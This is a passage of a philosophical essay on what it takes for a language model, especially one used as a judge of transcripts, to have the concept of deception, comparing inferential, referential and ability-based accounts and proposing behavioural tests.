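# When does a language model have a concept? Inferential, referential and ability-based criteria

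## What it means to say that a model has a concept

A concept is what a thinker uses to think about a thing, a kind of thing or a property. Someone who believes that rivers contain water, wonders whether Mars has water and wants a glass of water uses the concept *water* all three times. In *Concepts* (2023), Margolis and Laurence call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and note that categorization, inference, memory, learning and decision-making all depend on them.

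People now credit large language models with concepts too. An engineer may say that a model "has the concept of harm" because it refuses dangerous requests, or "knows what deception is" because it flags lies in a transcript. Such remarks matter most when the model is a model judge, used to grade, classify or monitor the outputs of people or other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes training methods in which a stronger model, instead of human raters, supplies the preferences used to train a new one. A judge that only seems to have the concept *deception* might assess ordinary transcripts correctly but fail on unusual ones, where its users most need it.

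Philosophers disagree about what would make it true that a model has a concept. Some of the disagreement is substantive, but some arises because they use the word "concept" for several different things.

### Concept, word, conception and reference

Words and concepts do not correspond one to one. English speakers use the word "bank" for two concepts, the side of a river and the place that keeps money, while "water" and the French "eau" express the same concept. So a model's fluent use of the word "deception" does not establish which concept, if any, the model uses it to express.

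A concept also differs from a conception, which is the body of beliefs, examples and associations that someone connects with the concept. A historian may know about Leibniz's calculus, his monads and his quarrel with Newton, while a novice knows only that he was a German philosopher. The novice can still ask the historian when Leibniz died and learn from the answer, because both are thinking about the same man. They share the concept *Leibniz* but have very different conceptions of him. Someone's conception can also change as they learn more while the concept stays the same. For language models, it is hard to say how much a model's conception can differ from ours before the model no longer shares our concept. A medical chatbot, for example, might know more than most patients about the causes and treatments of headaches but never have had one. Some philosophers would say that it has an unusual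 conception of *headache*, and others would deny that it has the concept at all.

Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing, kind or property it is about. The concept *Leibniz* refers to a man, and *water* refers to a substance. A general concept also has an extension, which is all the cases it correctly applies to. Two concepts can have the same reference and still differ. George Orwell was Eric Blair, but a reader can know that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* without knowing that Blair did. Margolis and Laurence quote a test for this from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Roughly, two concepts are distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. *Orwell* and *Blair* pass this test because "Orwell is Orwell" is uninformative, while "Orwell is Blair" may tell a reader something new.

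Theorists disagree about what concepts are. Most cognitive scientists take them to be mental representations, something like words in an inner code. Other theorists take them to be abilities, or abstract meanings that a thinker grasps. Margolis and Laurence conclude that the disagreement probably isn't just about how to use the word "concept", since each side ties its answer to a larger view of how to study the mind. The question of what it takes to *have* a concept arises on all of these views. The conditions a thinker must meet to have a given concept are called its possession conditions, and the accounts below differ over what they are.

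### The example of *deception*

The concept *deception* is a useful test case because people apply it every day and philosophers have defined it with some care, though they still disagree. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) adds that the deceiver must know or believe that the belief is false. Lying, on the traditional definition, is stating to another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it.

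Under these definitions, lying and deceiving can each occur without the other. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but "deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", so an attempt that produces no false belief is not deception. Deception also doesn't require a statement, since an unmarried person can deceive others by wearing a wedding ring.

Consider four cases.

- A plain lie. The seller of a used car knows that the brakes are worn and tells the buyer that they are sound. The buyer believes it.
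- An honest mistake. The seller says the same sentence to the buyer, and the brakes are just as worn, but a garage has told the seller that they are fine and the seller believes the garage.
- A true statement chosen to mislead. The seller knows that the brakes are worn and, when the buyer asks about them, replies that a garage checked them last month. That is true. The garage found them worn. The buyer concludes that they are sound.
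- A bluff in poker. A player with a weak hand bets heavily so that the opponent will take the hand for a strong one and fold, and the opponent does.

| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the agent aim at a false belief? | Is it a lie? | Is it deception? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No | Not on the traditional definition |
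| Misleading truth | No | Yes | Not on the traditional definition | Yes |
| Poker bluff | There is no statement | Yes | No | Yes, though the rules allow it |

Each case after the plain lie separates *deception* from a related concept that a careless learner might confuse with it. Someone who labels the honest mistake as deception may be responding to falsehood instead. If they don't count the misleading truth as deception, they may be responding only to lies. The bluff tests whether they have confused deception with wrongdoing, since every player has agreed to a game that allows bluffing.

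Philosophers disagree about some of the verdicts in the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that deception must be intentional, and they use the looser word "mislead" for unintentional cases. But Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allowed unintentional deception, so on their definition the seller who trusted the garage did deceive the buyer. Some writers also count any statement made in order to deceive as a lie, even if it is true. Thomas Carson discussed bargaining, which is similar to the bluff. He argued that when two hardened negotiators each expect the other to misstate their best price, the misstatements are not lies, because neither negotiator vouches for the figures.

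Chisholm and Feehan clearly had the concept *deception*, so if a model agrees with them about the honest mistake, that does not show that it lacks the concept. It may have a minority conception of deception. There would be more reason to doubt that the model has the concept if it treated the seller who knew and the seller who did not as alike in every respect, or if its verdict changed with the make of the car.

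Having the concept *deception* is also separate from deceiving others. An honest judge needs the concept to do the job, and a moth whose wings look like bark fools birds without having it.

### What having a concept is, and what shows it

A criterion for having a concept is constitutive if meeting it is what having the concept consists in, and evidential if meeting it is good evidence of having the concept. For example, a high temperature is evidence of infection, but an infection does not consist in a high temperature, and some patients have either one without the other.

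A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block shows why the difference matters for machines. In 1981 Block imagined a system, now usually called Blockhead, whose builders have stored in advance a sensible reply to anything a questioner might type. Its conversation is indistinguishable from an adult's, but all it does is look up the next reply. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that Blockhead would not be intelligent. If that is right, understanding does not consist in giving good answers. Good answers can still be excellent evidence of understanding, because no known person works the way Blockhead does.

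That reassurance is weaker for language models. Their training text may include the exact test question and its answer, a problem called data contamination, and a model that reproduces the answer has done roughly what Blockhead does. Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Blockheads. They recommend treating the Blockhead explanation as the default hypothesis and looking for evidence that refutes it.

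What it is to have a concept is a separate question from how we can tell whether a model has one. Suppose a researcher finds that a model correctly sorts 980 of 1,000 transcripts into deceptive and honest, and concludes that it has the concept *deception*. A colleague objects that having a concept doesn't consist in sorting transcripts. The researcher takes this as a complaint about the data and collects another thousand transcripts, but more data can't answer an objection about what having a concept is. The colleague would also be wrong to dismiss the score as irrelevant, because it can still be evidence that the model has the concept, just as a thermometer reading can be evidence of an illness.

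A model's failures also need careful interpretation. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone manages on a particular occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because the question is confusingly worded. They warn against reading human capacities into a model's fluent output, and against the opposite error of dismissing a capacity because the model has it in an unfamiliar way or falls short of a standard that people would not meet either.

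### Three families of accounts

On inferential accounts, to have a concept is to grasp enough of its inferential role, which comprises what entitles one to apply the concept, what follows from applying it and what applying it rules out. For example, someone who accepts that a seller deceived a buyer should conclude that the buyer ended up with a false belief, and should not then say that the seller told the buyer everything relevant. To test a model, an inferentialist would ask it what follows from the claim that the seller deceived the buyer, and what new information would lead it to withdraw the claim. On this view, text seems a promising way to learn concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, as summarized by van Duijn and colleagues, point out that people do not perceive justice, prime numbers or quarks directly either, and that text is a good source for the relations between such concepts.

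Referential accounts emphasize what a thought is about. A novice who makes few, perhaps mistaken, inferences about Leibniz is still thinking about him, so something other than good inference must determine what the thought is about. It might be the novice's place in a community of speakers who use the name, a causal link to Leibniz himself, or, on one prominent view, the function an internal state serves for the system that contains it. A referentialist would ask whether anything in a model stands for deception itself, rather than for the word "deception" and the sentences in which it tends to appear, and what makes this so.

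On an ability account, to have a concept is to be able to do certain things. Margolis and Laurence give the example of *cat*, which might be the ability to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Many philosophers add an ability to recombine concepts, so that a thinker who can think about a dishonest seller and a loyal dog can also think about a dishonest dog. By this test, a model has the concept *deception* if it can sort new cases, such as the bluff, and use the concept in unfamiliar combinations. Drawing inferences is an ability, so this family of accounts overlaps with the inferential one, and a theorist can borrow from more than one family. The families differ mainly over which facts are basic and which usually accompany the basic ones.

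Whether a model has a concept is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss consciousness separately from the understanding of language, with its own theories and much thinner evidence. Some philosophers hold that certain concepts, such as *pain*, require having had the experience. *Deception* is not the concept of a sensation, so we can set that debate aside.

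### How a language model works

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The model GPT-4, in an example from Millière and Buckner, receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model itself is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with up to a trillion or more adjustable numbers, its parameters. These begin as random values. During the first stage, pretraining, the network reads an enormous body of text and tries to predict each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. In symbols, training looks for the parameters Θ that maximize

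Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens that the network can consult. Truth does not appear in the formula, and neither do brakes or buyers. Whether a network can get good at predicting text about deception without coming to represent deception is one of the points on which the accounts divide.

Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list over many layers, using a mechanism called self-attention to draw on other tokens in the text. This lets the network determine, for example, what "it" refers to in a sentence. The numbers that the network computes while processing an input are its activations. They vary with the input, unlike the parameters, which stay fixed in ordinary use.

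Researchers with access to a model's activations can gather evidence that questioning the model cannot provide. Van Duijn and colleagues explain this with a story often used to test children. Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while Maxi is out. At the behavioural level, researchers ask the model where Maxi will look. They can also check whether the activations encode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. They can then alter the encoded belief, and if the model's answer changes, that is evidence that the model uses what it encodes.

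Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If you ask it a question, it may reply with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. It can fail a test because it does not answer in the required format, even when it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions carried out well. They also collect preferences between pairs of answers, train a second network to predict those preferences, and adjust the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. For mathematics and programming, they often use an automatic checker, which might give a reward of +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. An argument about what a pure text predictor can think about does not automatically apply to a model trained in these ways.

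Many current models also accept images, which the system converts into lists of numbers that the network processes together with the text. Developers also increasingly run models as agents. Van Duijn and colleagues use "agent" to mean a language model plus a harness, an ordinary program that writes the model's prompts, carries out its requests to search the web or run code, stores notes and returns the results to the model. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received some feedback from the world on its use of "delete", although mostly as more text.

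### Which thing is "the model"?

"The model" can mean the pretrained network, the assistant produced by further training, or the whole agent with its tools and notes. Whether the model has a concept may depend on which of these is meant. Given the first half of a swindler's letter, a pretrained network may well write the second half, while a trained assistant is more likely to warn the reader. An agent with a fraud manual on file can look up the definition of deception and apply it line by line to a company's emails. Someone who denies that the network has the concept of deception might accept that the agent has it.

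This would treat machines no more leniently than people. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook that its owner reliably consults can count as part of the owner's mind, and an agent's stored notes are a fair analogue. Additions around the network can also change a system's abilities. In one case that van Duijn and colleagues discuss, models that had failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably well once the system around them included explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

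Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes another candidate, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. On this view, a user talks to that entity rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If this is right, a concept that a user teaches in one conversation, without changing the parameters, might belong only to that conversation's entity.

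The choice between a language model and an agent built around it also affects which evidence is relevant. Van Duijn and colleagues find that nearly all the work on internal representations and mechanisms concerns language models on their own rather than agents. A finding about a model's activations may not hold for an agent that uses the model, and an agent's success doesn't show that the model could have succeeded alone.

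## Having a concept as drawing the right inferences

Philosophers usually present inferential accounts of concepts as theories of meaning, under the name inferential role semantics or, more broadly, conceptual role semantics. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) defines the broader theory as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's cognitive life, including perception, thought and decision-making. Inferential role is the part of that role that links thoughts to other thoughts, or sentences to other sentences. It includes what a thought would cause as well as what it does cause. For example, if finding out what the seller knew about the brakes would lead a buyer to apply the concept *deception*, that disposition is part of the concept's role in the buyer's mind, even if the buyer never finds out.

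Block traces the view to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars described three kinds of moves speakers make with words: from seeing something to saying something, from saying one thing to saying another, and from saying something to acting. Someone who fully commands the word "fire" says it on seeing flames, concludes that the room is hot, and leaves. A model that only reads and writes text is mostly limited to the second kind of move.

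Gilbert Harman applied the idea to thought. In an article partly reprinted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he claims that words get their meanings from the thoughts they express, and that thoughts get their contents from the concepts in them. He says concepts get their contents from their functional role in a person's psychology, which he takes to include relations to things in the world. Other defenders of the idea limit the role to what happens inside the person and treat reference as a second factor in meaning, mainly because of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment.

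People seem to learn many terms only together, which is one reason to believe some version of the theory. Block's example is Newtonian mechanics. "Force", "mass" and "momentum" have no definitions that use only other words, so students learn them by using them to solve problems. For the same reason, a modern chemist who wants to understand the theory of phlogiston has to learn how its supporters reasoned with their terms.

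### The rules for *and*

The theory works best for logical words. Three rules describe how people reason with "and":

- From p and q taken separately, infer "p and q".
- From "p and q", infer p.
- From "p and q", infer q.

Logicians call the rule that leads to an "and" sentence an introduction rule, and the rules that lead away from one elimination rules.

Christopher Peacocke turned these rules into a possession condition. *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (Ludwig, 1994) states it as follows. A thinker has the concept *and* if and only if the thinker has exactly one concept C for which inferences of these forms, with C in place of "and", are primitively compelling because of their form. An inference is primitively compelling if the thinker finds it compelling, has not derived it from other premises or principles, and does not need to take its correctness as answerable to anything else in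 order to have the concept.

These qualifications exclude some who only appear to have the concept. Someone who accepts each step only after looking it up in a logic textbook has derived it from something else. Someone who accepts "it is cold and wet, so it is wet" only because rain is hitting the window is not responding to the form of the inference. Neither is a language model that accepts such steps about the weather but not about invented things like blickets and feps.

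Peacocke also explains how the rules determine what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence. "And" stands for whichever truth function makes the rules preserve truth for every p and q. By the introduction rule, "p and q" must be true when both parts are true. It must be false when either part is false, because otherwise the rule for inferring that part would lead from a truth to a falsehood. That settles all four lines of the truth table, so in this case a pattern of inference fixes a meaning completely.

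### Rules that yield no concept

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", to show that inference rules alone are not enough to give a word a meaning. Its introduction rule lets us infer "p tonk q" from p, and its elimination rule lets us infer q from "p tonk q". Together, these rules let us infer any sentence from any other. For example, from "snow is white" we can infer "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that we can infer "the moon is made of cheese".

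Peacocke's requirement explains what is wrong with tonk. When p is true and q is false, the introduction rule requires "p tonk q" to be true, and the elimination rule requires it to be false. No truth function can satisfy both rules, so they give tonk nothing to stand for.

Other philosophers look for the fault in the rules themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* explains Nuel Belnap's proposal that a connective with given rules exists only if the rules conservatively extend the logic, meaning that adding them proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Tonk fails this test because adding it lets us prove old-vocabulary sentences such as "the moon is made of cheese". Michael Dummett wanted "harmony", which *Logical Metainferentialism* (2026) describes as a kind of match between introduction and elimination rules. Tonk lacks harmony because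 its elimination rule lets us infer far more than its introduction rule justifies. Belnap also noticed that the damage depends on the surrounding logic. Romero Rodríguez notes that tonk trivializes a theory whose consequence relation is transitive, meaning that if one sentence leads to a second and the second to a third, the first leads to the third.

### The inferences into and out of *deception*

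An ordinary concept can have rules of the same kind. *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (Gheorghiu, 2026) gives the example of *vixen*. One may infer "she is a vixen" from "she is a fox" and "she is female" together, and may infer either of those from "she is a vixen". *Deception*, as traditionally defined, works the same way but has four conditions. Let s be the deceiver, h the hearer or victim, and p what h ends up believing.

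1. s did something in order that h would believe p.
2. s believed that p was false.
3. p was false.
4. h came to believe p because of what s did.

One can infer that s deceived h about p from all four claims together, and can infer any of the four from the claim that s deceived h about p. If h saw through the trick or s was sincere, s did not deceive h about p.

The inferences that the concept does not license matter just as much. The claim "s deceived h about p" does not imply that s said anything false, because s can mislead h with a true statement. Nor does it imply that s did anything wrong, because a poker bluff is deceptive but not wrong.

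These rules are in harmony because the elimination rules return exactly what the introduction rule required. A careless judge may have rules that are not in harmony. Suppose a model calls it deception whenever someone believes a false statement, and also infers from "deception" that the speaker meant to mislead. It can then conclude from the garage's error that the seller, who trusted the garage, meant to mislead. Each inference may look normal when tested separately, but together they work like tonk and let the model reach a conclusion that the facts did not support.

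The four conditions also leave out much of what people infer. Most people expect a deceived buyer to trust the seller less afterwards, and many assume that a used-car seller who deceives does it for money. Chisholm and Feehan, who allowed unintentional deception, would reject some of the rules above. An inferential account therefore needs a way to decide which inferences belong to the concept and which merely reflect someone's conception of deception.

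### The objection from composition

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, argue that no acceptable way of deciding exists. Their argument goes as follows.

1. Meanings compose. Idioms aside, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together.
2. Whole inferential roles do not compose. Someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous infers "dangerous" from "brown cow", but neither "brown" nor "cow" supplies that inference.
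3. So the meaning of an expression is not its whole inferential role.
4. Roles in analytic inferences, those that are valid because of meaning alone, do compose. "Brown cow" gets the inference to "animal" from "cow".
5. So meaning could be a role in analytic inferences, but only if there is a principled line between analytic inferences and the rest.
6. W. V. Quine persuaded most philosophers that no such line exists.

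Fodor and Lepore conclude that we must give up compositionality, inferential role semantics, or the rejection of the analytic/synthetic distinction. They think we must keep compositionality, because it explains how people who know a finite vocabulary can understand endless new sentences.

Fodor and Lepore accept that composition makes some inferences analytic, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown", but they say this doesn't rescue the distinction between analytic inferences and the rest. That inference depends on the structure of the phrase, whereas the inferential theory has to separate "cow, so animal" from "cow, so dangerous if brown", which both depend on the word "cow". Defining analytic inferences as the ones that meaning guarantees would be circular, since the theory was supposed to explain meaning.

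Fodor and Lepore think the problem remains if roles consist of probabilities, as in a theory of Hartry Field's. The probability that a cow is dangerous and the probability that a brown thing is dangerous don't determine the probability that a brown cow is dangerous. Suppose a farmer believes that the farm has 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, that four in each group are dangerous, and that only five things are brown cows. The probability of danger is then 0.004 for a cow and the same for a brown thing. For a brown cow, it could be 0.8, if the four dangerous cows are also the four dangerous brown things, or zero, if the dangerous cows are white and the dangerous brown things are dogs.

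Block (1993) replies in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* that this leaves out most of the role. On Field's theory, the role of a sentence is its probability given each of the other sentences. The role of "this brown thing is dangerous" includes its probability given "this is a cow", which is 0.8 in one version of the farm example and zero in the other. Block builds the role of a word out of the roles of all the sentences that contain it. If the inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" counts toward a role, it is already part of the role of "snake", and the role of "rattling snake" is a function of the roles of its words.

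I think Block is right about the formal point, but the reply comes at a price.

A word's role now contains the role of every sentence in which the word appears, so it cannot explain how someone understands a new sentence. Block accepts that explaining this requires a separate psychological theory. The rest of the objection is a worry about holism, the view that every inference involving a word contributes to its meaning.

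### Could two thinkers share a concept?

If every inference counts toward meaning, anyone who infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" means something different by it from anyone who does not. Block points out that the two then cannot disagree about whether rattling snakes are dangerous, because the sentence one accepts does not mean what the other rejects. He adds that people cannot change their minds, since accepting a sentence they had rejected would change its meaning. On this view, a model used as a judge that learned about a new kind of fraud would lose its old concept *deception* and acquire another, and its users could never say that it had judged a case of deception wrongly.

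Fodor and Lepore describe the usual argument for holism, which is that some inferential relations help to constitute meaning, and no principled line separates those that do from those that don't, so all of them do. They point out that this is a slippery-slope argument, and that such arguments are notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions. For example, the lack of a sharp line between bald people and everyone else doesn't mean that everyone is bald.

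Most inferentialists therefore try to single out a core of inferences. Peacocke's core consists of the primitively compelling ones. Block reports that Paul Horwich prefers the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Boghossian's *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?* (1993) defends the idea of a core against Quine's followers. Boghossian argues that anyone who thinks there are facts about what words mean must accept facts about whether two words mean the same. If "vixen" and "female fox" mean the same, then replacing "vixen" with "female fox" turns "she is a vixen, so she is a fox" into a truth of logic, which makes the inference analytic. Fodor and Lepore also believe in facts about meaning, so the argument applies to them.

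But even a legitimate core can be too small to distinguish one concept from another. Block observes that the traditional analytic truths about cats (they are animals, they are grown-up kittens) have exact counterparts for dogs, so these truths separate *cat* from *dog* only by the words they use. In *Unpacking a dog*, a review of Peacocke's book, Fodor doubts that *dog* has any non-trivial core. Even "dogs are animals" could fail if dogs turned out to be Martian robots, and someone who discovered this would still be thinking about dogs. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* also questions the line between constitutive inferences and those that rest on factual beliefs, and argues that Peacocke's account is circular.

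The inferences that define *deception* are easier to identify than those that define *dog*. Deception has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, and its traditional definition gives it a core that separates it from *lying* and *error*. Chisholm and Feehan would dispute the part of that core concerning intention, but they and their opponents agree that a deceived person has a false belief and that the deceiver played some part in it. An inferentialist can treat this agreement as the shared concept and the dispute over intention as a difference in conception, but would need to argue for that choice.

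The other reply to holism requires only that roles be similar, not identical. Block suggests that sufficiently similar roles may be all psychology needs to generalize about people or explain how they change their minds. Fodor and Lepore answer that nobody has any idea how to make this work. If meaning were graded, composition would be too, and they see little sense in saying that "John loves Mary" only sort of expresses the proposition that John loves Mary.

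Measuring similarity is also difficult. Suppose two judges share 90 of 100 inferences from "deception". Counting an inference as shared requires deciding that both judges mean the same thing by its conclusion, for instance by "false belief", and that depends on further inferences. Researchers can match the judges' inferences word by word, which may be good enough for predicting when their verdicts will differ. But this method assumes that the judges mean the same thing by the same words, so it cannot explain what sameness of meaning is.

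### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that language models probably have important aspects of meaning. They are responding to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. The octopus could talk about coconuts but could not pick one out, and Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn meanings.

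Piantadosi and Hill reply that, for people too, a word's meaning doesn't come from knowing what it refers to. Their example is a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance. People know roughly that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. The example shows that nobody learns *postage stamp* as a list of objects, but it doesn't show that the concept could exist without reference. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it does, and treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role.

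On this view, a system's meanings depend on how its internal states relate to one another. A symbol, whatever it is made of, means AND only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE. So nobody can determine what a model means by looking only at its architecture, its training text or the fact that it predicts words. A model might learn the right relations from text because human thought produced the text, much as a person can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

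Piantadosi and Hill cite as evidence work on the geometry of models' internal representations. A model represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space with many dimensions. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained on text could recover key parts of the geometry of colour space. Other researchers aligned the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them without a list of matching words. Piantadosi and Hill also acknowledge gaps, including a greater tendency to err in hypothetical and counterfactual reasoning.

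Millière and Buckner doubt that this geometry amounts to conceptual role. Traditionally, they note, a conceptual role involves complex patterns of inference within something like a mental theory, and it is debatable whether similarity among vectors is enough for that. The mathematics supports them. Researchers often measure how close two vectors u and v are by the cosine of the angle between them:

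cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The similarity score is the same whichever vector comes first, so "vixen" is exactly as close to "fox" as "fox" is to "vixen". But the inference from "vixen" to "fox" is valid, and the reverse is not. Closeness also doesn't show whether one word implies or excludes another. "Deception" and "honesty" appear in similar sentences and may have similar vectors, although a speaker who applies one to an act should usually not apply the other.

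This counts against similarity as evidence of inferential role, but models could still have such roles. A transformer revises its vectors layer by layer, and these revisions could carry out inferences that run in one direction only. Millière and Buckner themselves say that models are excellent at producing definitions and paraphrases and perform well on tests of inference between sentences. Such results are more direct evidence about inferential role than a map of distances is.

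### A causal criterion for *deception*

Boghossian gives a simple causal picture of inference in which a thinker's beliefs are sentences in a box. The thinker is disposed to infer q from p if having p in the box tends to cause q to appear there. Nobody knows whether a language model has anything like a belief box, but an experimenter can replace belief with a measurable kind of acceptance. Let A(q | t) be the probability that the model, after reading text t, answers yes when asked whether q follows, averaged over several wordings of the question. By changing only t, the experimenter can find out what causes the model to accept q.

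A model then meets the criterion for having the concept *deception*, as traditionally defined, if it does the following without a definition in the prompt. The experimenter can choose the thresholds but should fix them in advance.

- **Introduction.** The experimenter writes stories that avoid "deceive" and related words, each in 16 versions that cover every combination of the four conditions being met or unmet. A("s deceived h about p" | story) is at least 0.9 when all four conditions hold and at most 0.1 in the other 15 versions.
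- **Elimination.** Given only the sentence "s deceived h about p", with no story, the model accepts each of the four conditions with a probability of at least 0.9. It accepts "s said something false" and "s did something wrong" with a probability of at most 0.1.
- **Exclusion.** Told that s deceived h about p and that h never believed p, the model answers at least nine times in ten that both cannot be true.
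- **Form.** The model stays within these limits when the experimenter changes the names, the trade, the topic and the style of the stories.

The elimination test has to leave out the story because a model could otherwise get the buyer's false belief directly from it, without using *deception* at all. A further test checks whether the concept connects the grounds for calling something deception with what follows from it. The experimenter adds an invented rule, such as that any deception by the seller voids the sale, and asks only whether the sale is void. The model's answer should change with the four conditions just as its verdict on deception does.

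Tonk-like rules are just as easy to test for. The experimenter gives the model the story of the seller who trusted the garage and asks whether the seller meant to mislead the buyer. In a second run, the experimenter first asks whether the seller deceived the buyer, then repeats the original question. If answering the extra question makes the model more likely to say that the seller meant to mislead the buyer, its rules for "deception" are producing a conclusion that the story does not support.

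Someone who shares Chisholm and Feehan's view could disagree with the traditional verdict on up to three of the 16 versions, those in which the seller causes a false belief but doesn't aim at it, doesn't know it is false, or both. To allow for their view, an experimenter should leave those versions and the elimination rules about the seller's aim and belief unscored.

In all these tests, the experimenter decides which inferences are right. The model tends to make some mistaken inferences as well as sound ones, so its tendency to make an inference is not enough to make that inference correct. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, looks for the standard of correctness in the norms that speakers hold one another to.

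## Having a concept as answering for what one says

Brandom set out his theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994). One of his standard examples is a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable about colours as a person is. Brandom still denies that it has the concept *red*, because it can do nothing else with the word, such as conclude that the thing is coloured or notice a conflict with "That's green". A person who says "That's red" has made a claim, and listeners may draw conclusions from it, ask for reasons, and object if it is false.

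A language model can do more than the parrot, since it can state what follows from "red" and what "red" excludes. But Brandom thinks having a concept takes more than extra dispositions. It also depends on what a claim commits the speaker to, whether or not the speaker is inclined to draw the conclusion. Suppose someone calls a report deceptive but denies that anyone came to believe anything false. On a purely causal theory, "deception" just has an unusual role in that person's thinking, whereas Brandom would say the person has made a mistake.

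This view helps with the worry that people share no concepts if every inference counts toward meaning, because speakers who infer differently can still answer to the same norms. Shuhei Shimamura defended a reply of this kind to Fodor and Lepore at a Zürich conference, according to the summaries in *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism* (2025).

### Keeping score

Sellars wrote that to call something knowledge is to place it in the "logical space of reasons". *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) quotes his explanation that this is the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says". Brandom describes what happens there as a game of giving and asking for reasons, which he explains using four notions.

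A commitment is a claim that a speaker has undertaken to defend against a proper challenge. Speakers are also committed to whatever follows from their claims, including consequences they haven't noticed. An entitlement is the right to a commitment. A speaker can gain it by giving a reason, by having observed the facts, or by citing someone else who did, and listeners usually grant it until they have grounds for a challenge. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People who contradict themselves are committed to both claims but can't be entitled to both. Scorekeeping means tracking one another's commitments and entitlements.

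Suppose a chain of garages tells its investors that no customer complained about its brakes last year, and the investors believe it. A language model acting as a judge calls the report deceptive. The table shows the score kept by an auditor who accepts the traditional definition of deception.

| What happens | What the model is committed to | What it is entitled to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model calls the report deceptive. | The claim about complaints is false, and the author believed it was false and meant investors to believe it. | All of this, until someone challenges it |
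| The auditor asks for a reason. The model answers that the author already had a log of 40 complaints. | The same, and that the log reached the author before the report came out. | All of this, if the log is genuine |
| The auditor points out that the log reached the author a week after the report came out. | The same as before. | Only that the claim is false and that the author meant investors to believe it |
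| The model withdraws the charge and says only that the report is wrong about the complaints. | The claim is false. | The same |

After the auditor's second challenge, the model has a commitment without an entitlement and must resolve this. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a dialogue system based on Brandom's theory that makes the options precise. Let C be the claims a speaker has asserted and D the claims the speaker has denied. The position [C : D] is incoherent if nobody could be entitled to all the assertions in C and all the denials in D together. If the model accepts the auditor's dates and denies that the author knew of the complaints, then C contains "the report is deceptive" and D contains "the author believed the claim was false".

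A speaker in this position can retract a claim, refine it, or contest the supposed conflict. The model in the example retracts. It could instead have refined its charge by saying that the report "misled" investors, a looser word that covers unintentional cases. It could also have contested the conflict by siding with Chisholm and Feehan, who allowed unintentional deception. An auditor who agreed with them would have kept a different score, since on Brandom's account each participant keeps score from their own point of view. But if a model replies "You're right" and leaves the report on its list of deceptive documents, it has not retracted the charge.

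### Plus and quus

It might seem simpler to say that speakers follow a rule if their behaviour regularly fits it. Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument against this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Take someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

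Every sum this person has done fits quus as well as plus, so their past answers don't settle which one they have meant by "+". The right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 if they have meant plus and 5 if they have meant quus.

A model judge raises the same problem. Suppose it has labelled 1,000 transcripts correctly, all of them under 50,000 words. Its labels fit the rule that a transcript is deceptive if someone in it deceives someone. They fit a second rule equally well, which gives the same verdicts on transcripts up to 50,000 words but calls any longer transcript deceptive if it contains a falsehood.

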